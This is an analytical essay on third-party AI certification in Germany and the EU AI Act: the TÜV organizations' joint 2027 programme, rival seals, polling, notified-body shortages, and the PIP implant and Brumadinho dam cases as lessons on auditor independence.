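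The Lab has had a clearer role in MISSION KI, a German project for systems below the high-risk threshold. According to acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023), the federal government gave the initiative €32 million, which also had to pay for AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern, among other things. The Lab joined a consortium with PwC Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, the electrical engineering association VDE, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. They wanted to develop test standards and a voluntary German quality label for AI based on them.

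VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) reports that the partners presented a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal on 26 November 2025. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* lists the Lab as one of the standard's developers.

### The joint programme for 2027

Exactly a year later, the heads of the TÜV organizations presented a certification programme of their own in Berlin. It is their first joint one for AI and will go into regular operation in 2027, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The Lab developed the procedures. As Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, explains, customers can choose among three voluntary certifications:

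| Certification | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Check basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk area |
| AI Risk Coverage | Assess the risks of a specific use, and check through documents and site visits how the provider limits them |
| AI Assurance | Also test selected properties of the system, such as how it copes with unexpected inputs |

The recruitment program is high-risk, so it would not be eligible for AI Core Check. Under AI Risk Coverage, testers might ask how the provider looked for and addressed discrimination against older applicants, then visit the company to see whether the safeguards exist. Under AI Assurance, they might also test the program with CVs that have strange layouts or missing dates.

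Of the three descriptions, only the one for AI Assurance mentions testing how the system behaves, and only for selected properties. A program could pass a test on strange CVs without anyone measuring whether it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Hesse rightly says that a certificate has to make clear what the testers examined. The evidence they require will also vary with the use and its risks, according to the *manage it* article "TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb". That makes sense for the individual customer but will make certificates harder to compare.

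The three pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police, and CoPilot Pflege. The TÜV-Verband says the pilots ended successfully. But Hesse reports that the association still has to use experience from the pilots to finalise its test criteria. The association therefore announced the launch before the criteria were final, and "successfully" cannot mean that the three systems met them.

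### What the companies sell on their own

TÜV SÜD, one of the Lab's owners, has not waited for the joint programme. In November 2025, it began offering voluntary conformity certificates to manufacturers that want an outside review before the compulsory procedure (TÜV SÜD, 2025). It reviews the technical documentation and the product's conformity, then certifies that the product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements, so buyers have to check which ones the certificate covers. TÜV SÜD points out that the certificate does not replace the manufacturer's legal declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to affix the CE mark.

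TÜV SÜD also has a test mark for low-risk AI. Its first uses include software that makes automatic sliding doors waste less energy, and driverless vehicles that move goods within a company's premises. AI Core Check covers roughly the same kind of AI, so from 2027 customers may have to choose between TÜV SÜD's mark and the joint certificate, or work out how the MISSION KI standard differs from both. TÜV NORD sells testing, certification and consulting for AI.

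TÜV Saar, a smaller company that is not one of the Lab's five founders, also has a seal, *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025). Its requirements come from the AI Act and from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. The examination starts with whether the product is an AI system and whether the Act prohibits what it does.

TÜV AUSTRIA has gone further on its own than the other TÜV companies. It runs TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture with Johannes Kepler University Linz and a software research centre in Hagenberg, and has worked with both since 2020 on a scheme called TRUSTED AI. The scheme covers performance, robustness, secure software development and data protection. Customers can start with a gap analysis, go on to technical inspections and end with a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a TRUSTIFAI press release.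 In that September release, the managing director, Michael Weberberger, told companies they need not wait for future certification programmes or finished standards. The German TÜV organizations presented their programme ten weeks later.

TÜV AUSTRIA also disagrees with the practice of some of its sister companies, though it does not name them. In *The EU AI Act is in force* (2024), it warned against treating certificates based exclusively on "paper audits" as suitable for high-risk AI, and insisted that an assessment include the system's function and performance. It added that its own audits of complex models had been affordable for the audited companies, but gave no prices.

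If this objection is right, TÜV Saar's largely document-based seal would be a poor basis for trusting high-risk AI, and so would a TÜV SÜD certificate if the review stopped at the technical documentation. AI Risk Coverage adds site visits, which can show whether a documented safeguard exists in practice, but the testers may still never run the program on new cases. The objection does not apply to the properties that AI Assurance tests.

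TÜV AUSTRIA is right that paperwork cannot show how many bleeds a program misses. But someone still has to read the documents and talk to the manufacturer to find out whether it investigates complaints, because testing the program on a sample of scans will not show this. TÜV AUSTRIA's own scheme examines both the development process and the results.

### Who may carry out the compulsory checks?

None of these offers makes a company a notified body under the Act. In November 2025, TÜV SÜD wrote that the procedures for establishing and designating these bodies were still under way. As far as public announcements show, no TÜV company has since been designated or said that it has applied.

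The designations that several TÜV companies already hold under older product laws should help them to qualify.

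## How strong is the case for mandatory outside testing, given who makes it?

The TÜV-Verband is right that a company testing its own AI has a reason to pass it. But an inspector the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. TÜV companies have approved a breast implant manufacturer that was committing fraud and a dam that later collapsed. The case for outside testing therefore depends on who picks and pays the tester, and on what the tester has to examine.

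### What the polls show

The association supports its demands with opinion polls. For the *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026*, the polling company forsa surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 people aged 16 and over online.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| See AI risks that nobody can currently assess | 90% |
| Consider a duty to report serious AI safety incidents important | 95% |
| Favour mandatory independent tests before high-risk systems go into use | 94% |
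| Favour new tests after major changes or updates | 91% |
| Consider voluntary certification by independent bodies important | 73% |
| Trust independent testing organizations most to check safety | 55% |
| Trust manufacturers most to check safety | 6% |

The last two results concern whom people would trust *most* to check AI reliably, so the 6% for manufacturers doesn't mean that everyone else distrusts them. Another 39% named neither group.

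Respondents supported almost every safety measure in the poll, so it shows little about which they would choose if they could not have them all. Someone who favours mandatory tests may change their mind if the tests make a product more expensive or delay it by a year, or may prefer a public inspector to a private one. The 94% is good evidence that mandatory testing would be popular, but the public cannot know whether the tests would find the faults.

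The worry seems real, because Bitkom, the digital industry's own association, found it too. According to Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), 92% of respondents want an off switch for every AI system and nearly half fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Yet in another Bitkom poll, of 1,003 people, 69% saw AI as more of an opportunity and 27% saw it as more of a risk.

On 7 September 2026, the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* put the share of respondents who fear incalculable risks at 79%, not 90%. The 79% figure matches the 2025 poll, and the new results came out only in late November. The association used its polling to promote the joint certification programme both times, opening the September release with the 79% and citing the 73% who value voluntary certification when it launched the programme in November.

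Concern has grown along with use, though the reason isn't clear from the polls. In the association's 2023 ChatGPT poll, 23% of respondents had used the chatbot. The share who had used or tried generative AI was 53% in 2024, 65% in 2025 and 81% in 2026. According to the September release, only 53% of users trust the answers to be correct.

### Attacks on companies

The association also surveys companies about cybersecurity, together with Germany's federal office for information security. For their 2025 study, Ipsos questioned 506 companies with at least ten employees, and 15% reported a security incident in the previous twelve months. A study in October 2026 covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The press release *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that 84% feared agents would make wrong decisions based on false information. The association released this result ahead of an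 AI summit in Dublin, with a call for mandatory independent tests of powerful AI.

Only about one German company in ten has procedures for security incidents involving AI, according to a forsa survey reported that month in dpa-AFX's *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet* (2026). A press release from the same day, *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* (2026), adds that one company in six reports incidents.

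These surveys support better security more clearly than they support conformity assessment. The 84% figure measures what companies fear, not how often agents go wrong. Criminals who write phishing emails with a language model will not seek certification, and testing recruitment software will not stop them. Testing the language model before release might make it harder to misuse, which supports the association's newer demand better than its older one.

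### How much money is at stake?

If the Commission extended outside assessment to recruitment, education and the other Annex III uses, the TÜV companies would compete for fees from providers that now assess themselves. *Die Zeit*'s AI-generated summary of its article by Juergens says the TÜV companies can expect lucrative business from stricter EU rules, but it gives no figure.

The Commission estimated in 2021 that verification could cost a provider €3,000 to €7,500 per high-risk system. At that price, checking 10,000 systems (an assumed number, not a forecast) would cost providers €30 million to €75 million. Winning all of that work would add only 1% to 2.5% to TÜV Rheinland's 2025 revenue. But the Commission's estimate looks low for a test that needs fresh brain scans and doctors to label them, and providers would pay again after substantial modifications.

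The association's financial interest is a reason to discount claims that rest on its word, such as its statement to the Bundestag that manufacturers often lack the skills or equipment for a full check. That interest does not make its argument wrong, and providers have an interest too, because self-assessment saves them the fee and leaves the decision with them.

### Cost, delay and missing standards

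The shortage of notified bodies is a serious objection to mandatory outside testing, because it has already caused trouble for medical devices. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, warned about it repeatedly after the EU tightened its medical device rules. The Commission reported that by October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly so that hospitals would not lose devices they needed.

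The TÜV-Verband proposes designating testing bodies faster and building on the designations they already hold. This would reduce paperwork but would not increase the number of people who can test machine learning systems.

In the debate over cost, DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry association, has backed self-assessment as the normal route. VDMA, the German machinery manufacturers' association, complained that the AI Act duplicated machinery law, and legislators have since changed the Act so that it no longer applies directly to machinery. The TÜV-Verband also opposes duplicate requirements. It responds to the cost objection by saying that outside assessment relieves the public authorities, and it has suggested financial support for small firms. Both points concern who should pay. They don't establish whether the checks are worth the money, and the association has not published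 an estimate of how much harm they would prevent.

The other problem is that testers still lack an agreed standard for passing something like the brain-scan program. The association replies that the manufacturer has the same difficulty when it assesses itself. That is true, but a manufacturer that has to use an outside body could still pick the most lenient one.

### Who else wants outside checks?

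The federation of German consumer organizations, vzbv, has no testing business and supports more outside assessment, though on narrower terms than the TÜV-Verband. vzbv's *Compliance with AI-rules* (2022) proposed that providers of all Annex III systems should have to use an outside body unless they complied with all the relevant harmonised standards. This would have put the job-ranking program under much the same rule as biometric systems.

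Until standards exist, the vzbv's proposal would require nearly as much outside testing as the TÜV-Verband wants. After that, providers could go back to assessing themselves. The vzbv also wanted lower fees for small providers and the option of a voluntary outside assessment at any risk level. It expected outside checks to help small companies earn consumers' trust and so compete with large ones.

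The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute that studies digitalization, has published a stronger call for mandatory outside testing. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) urges Germany to press the Commission to use its power under Article 43(6) to make outside audits binding for all high-risk systems. However, two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, an IT testing company in the TÜV NORD group, so the paper is not independent support.

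The case for mandatory outside testing has to be judged on its evidence. One example is a Rotterdam system for detecting welfare fraud, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. Journalists revealed the problem, which internal checks had missed. This is good evidence for letting outsiders examine AI, though the journalists were not certifiers working for the system's owner.

Another example, similar to the job-ranking program, is Workday's applicant-screening software. A US court allowed an age-discrimination claim over the software to proceed as a collective action. Berendt and colleagues treat this as a harm that internal checks missed, but the ruling was procedural and did not establish that the software discriminated.

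They are more careful about independence. They acknowledge that some people exclude auditors with any financial relationship to the audited company, while others accept paid audits if conflicts of interest are managed. Their own definition allows accredited testing bodies, but also academics, journalists and affected communities. They also want repeated audits and a central register of the results, which would make it easier to notice a tester that passes every company. The register would be open to authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public.

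### The breast implants TÜV Rheinland did not examine

TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From 1997 it assessed PIP's quality management system, and it also examined design documents, but it did not certify each batch of implants. PIP was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and the French authorities took them off the market in 2010. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the founder of fraud in 2013.

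According to the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The records could have shown how little approved silicone PIP was buying.

The courts have disagreed about how far TÜV Rheinland was to blame. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed a patient's claim. In 2020, it held that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients if they breach their duties. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and litigation over damages continued.

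TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it and that it carried out its duties under the rules of the time, which did require little. An AI provider could attempt a similar deception by documenting one model and selling another. The EU's newer medical device rules require a surprise audit at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. The AI Act's notified-body procedure requires periodic audits and allows further tests, but does not require surprise visits. The stricter medical rule would cover the brain-scan program but not a face-recognition system.

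### The dam TÜV SÜD declared stable

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary to assess the dam, and the subsidiary had declared it stable in 2018.

Its engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for one type of failure, meaning the dam's estimated strength was only 9% greater than the load on it. Experts had recommended at least 1.3. In emails that investigators obtained, engineers doubted whether they could sign and expected pressure from Vale. Prosecutors also allege that Vale had replaced another consultancy that would not accept such a low factor.

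In 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. By January 2025, six years after the collapse, no court had convicted anyone. Relatives of victims and the municipality of Brumadinho also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says the stability declarations complied with the applicable rules.

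TÜV SÜD's subsidiary was not acting as a notified body at Brumadinho, so the case is weak evidence about EU designation rules. It is more relevant to client pressure, because the subsidiary issued the declaration even after TÜV SÜD's engineers found a worrying number. In the silicone fraud, TÜV Rheinland had not looked for the deception.

Neither disaster supports self-assessment, because PIP could have cheated even more easily if nobody had visited, and Vale wanted the dam declared stable. Two disasters also don't provide an error rate for companies that carry out huge numbers of inspections.

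### Can the client pay without getting its way?

A tester that fails a client may lose the next contract to a competitor. The loss comes at once, while the harm from passing a bad product may come years later or never. Reputation gives testers a reason to be strict, because a certificate from a tester known for leniency is worth less. But several competing companies share the TÜV name, so the others bear part of the damage from one company's leniency.

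Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment.

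Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider generally chooses its notified body. The association's demand for public or publicly mandated testers of frontier models would allow something closer to the Gujarat experiment, but the association has not asked for random assignment or a central fund for the job-ranking program.

The Act has other safeguards. A notified body may not help to develop the systems it assesses, or provide consultancy that conflicts with its independence. This matters because TÜV NORD, for example, sells both AI consulting and certification. Notified bodies also need liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. National authorities can restrict or withdraw a body's designation, and accreditation bodies keep monitoring the competence of the notified bodies they accredit.

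These rules make serious negligence riskier for the tester, but they do less to prevent small favours to clients. An accreditor can check that a testing company has competent staff and follows its procedures, and still not know whether it gave one client the benefit of the doubt. Courts may settle liability only long after the harm, as the PIP litigation shows. Liability is also harder to establish for the job-ranking program, because a rejected applicant may never learn that the software caused the rejection.

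### An independent check can still miss the problem

Even an honest tester needs a suitable procedure. Jacobs and colleagues argue that an AI assessment has to examine both the system and the organization behind it, and that someone must keep monitoring the system in use. A program that keeps learning may get worse after it passes, and an opaque program may behave unexpectedly in a new hospital.

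The AI Act's notified-body procedure largely meets both conditions. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system, returns to check that the provider follows it, and can take into account what the provider learns from monitoring the product after sale. But this procedure applies only to some biometric systems. The provider of the job-ranking program has to monitor it after sale, but no notified body checks whether the monitoring works.

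For AI in products such as lifts and toys, the Act adds checks of the technical documentation, and possibly tests, to the older product procedure. It does not add the audit of the quality management system. If the older procedure has no such audit either, Jacobs and colleagues consider the assessment of a continuously learning or opaque system inconclusive, even though an independent body carries it out.

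Under the toy safety directive, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards may not need a check by an outside body. Read literally, the AI Act would then not classify AI in such a toy as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading because it would leave part of Article 43(3) without a purpose. They think the AI would still be high-risk, and the manufacturer could skip the outside check only if it also followed harmonised standards for the AI requirements.

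In 2021, the TÜV-Verband criticized tying AI's risk class to older product law, and Jacobs and colleagues cite its paper. That criticism has held up well. But the same analysis weakens the association's broader claim that an independent check ensures compliance, because sending more AI products through the old procedures would give the testers more work without making those procedures suitable for AI.
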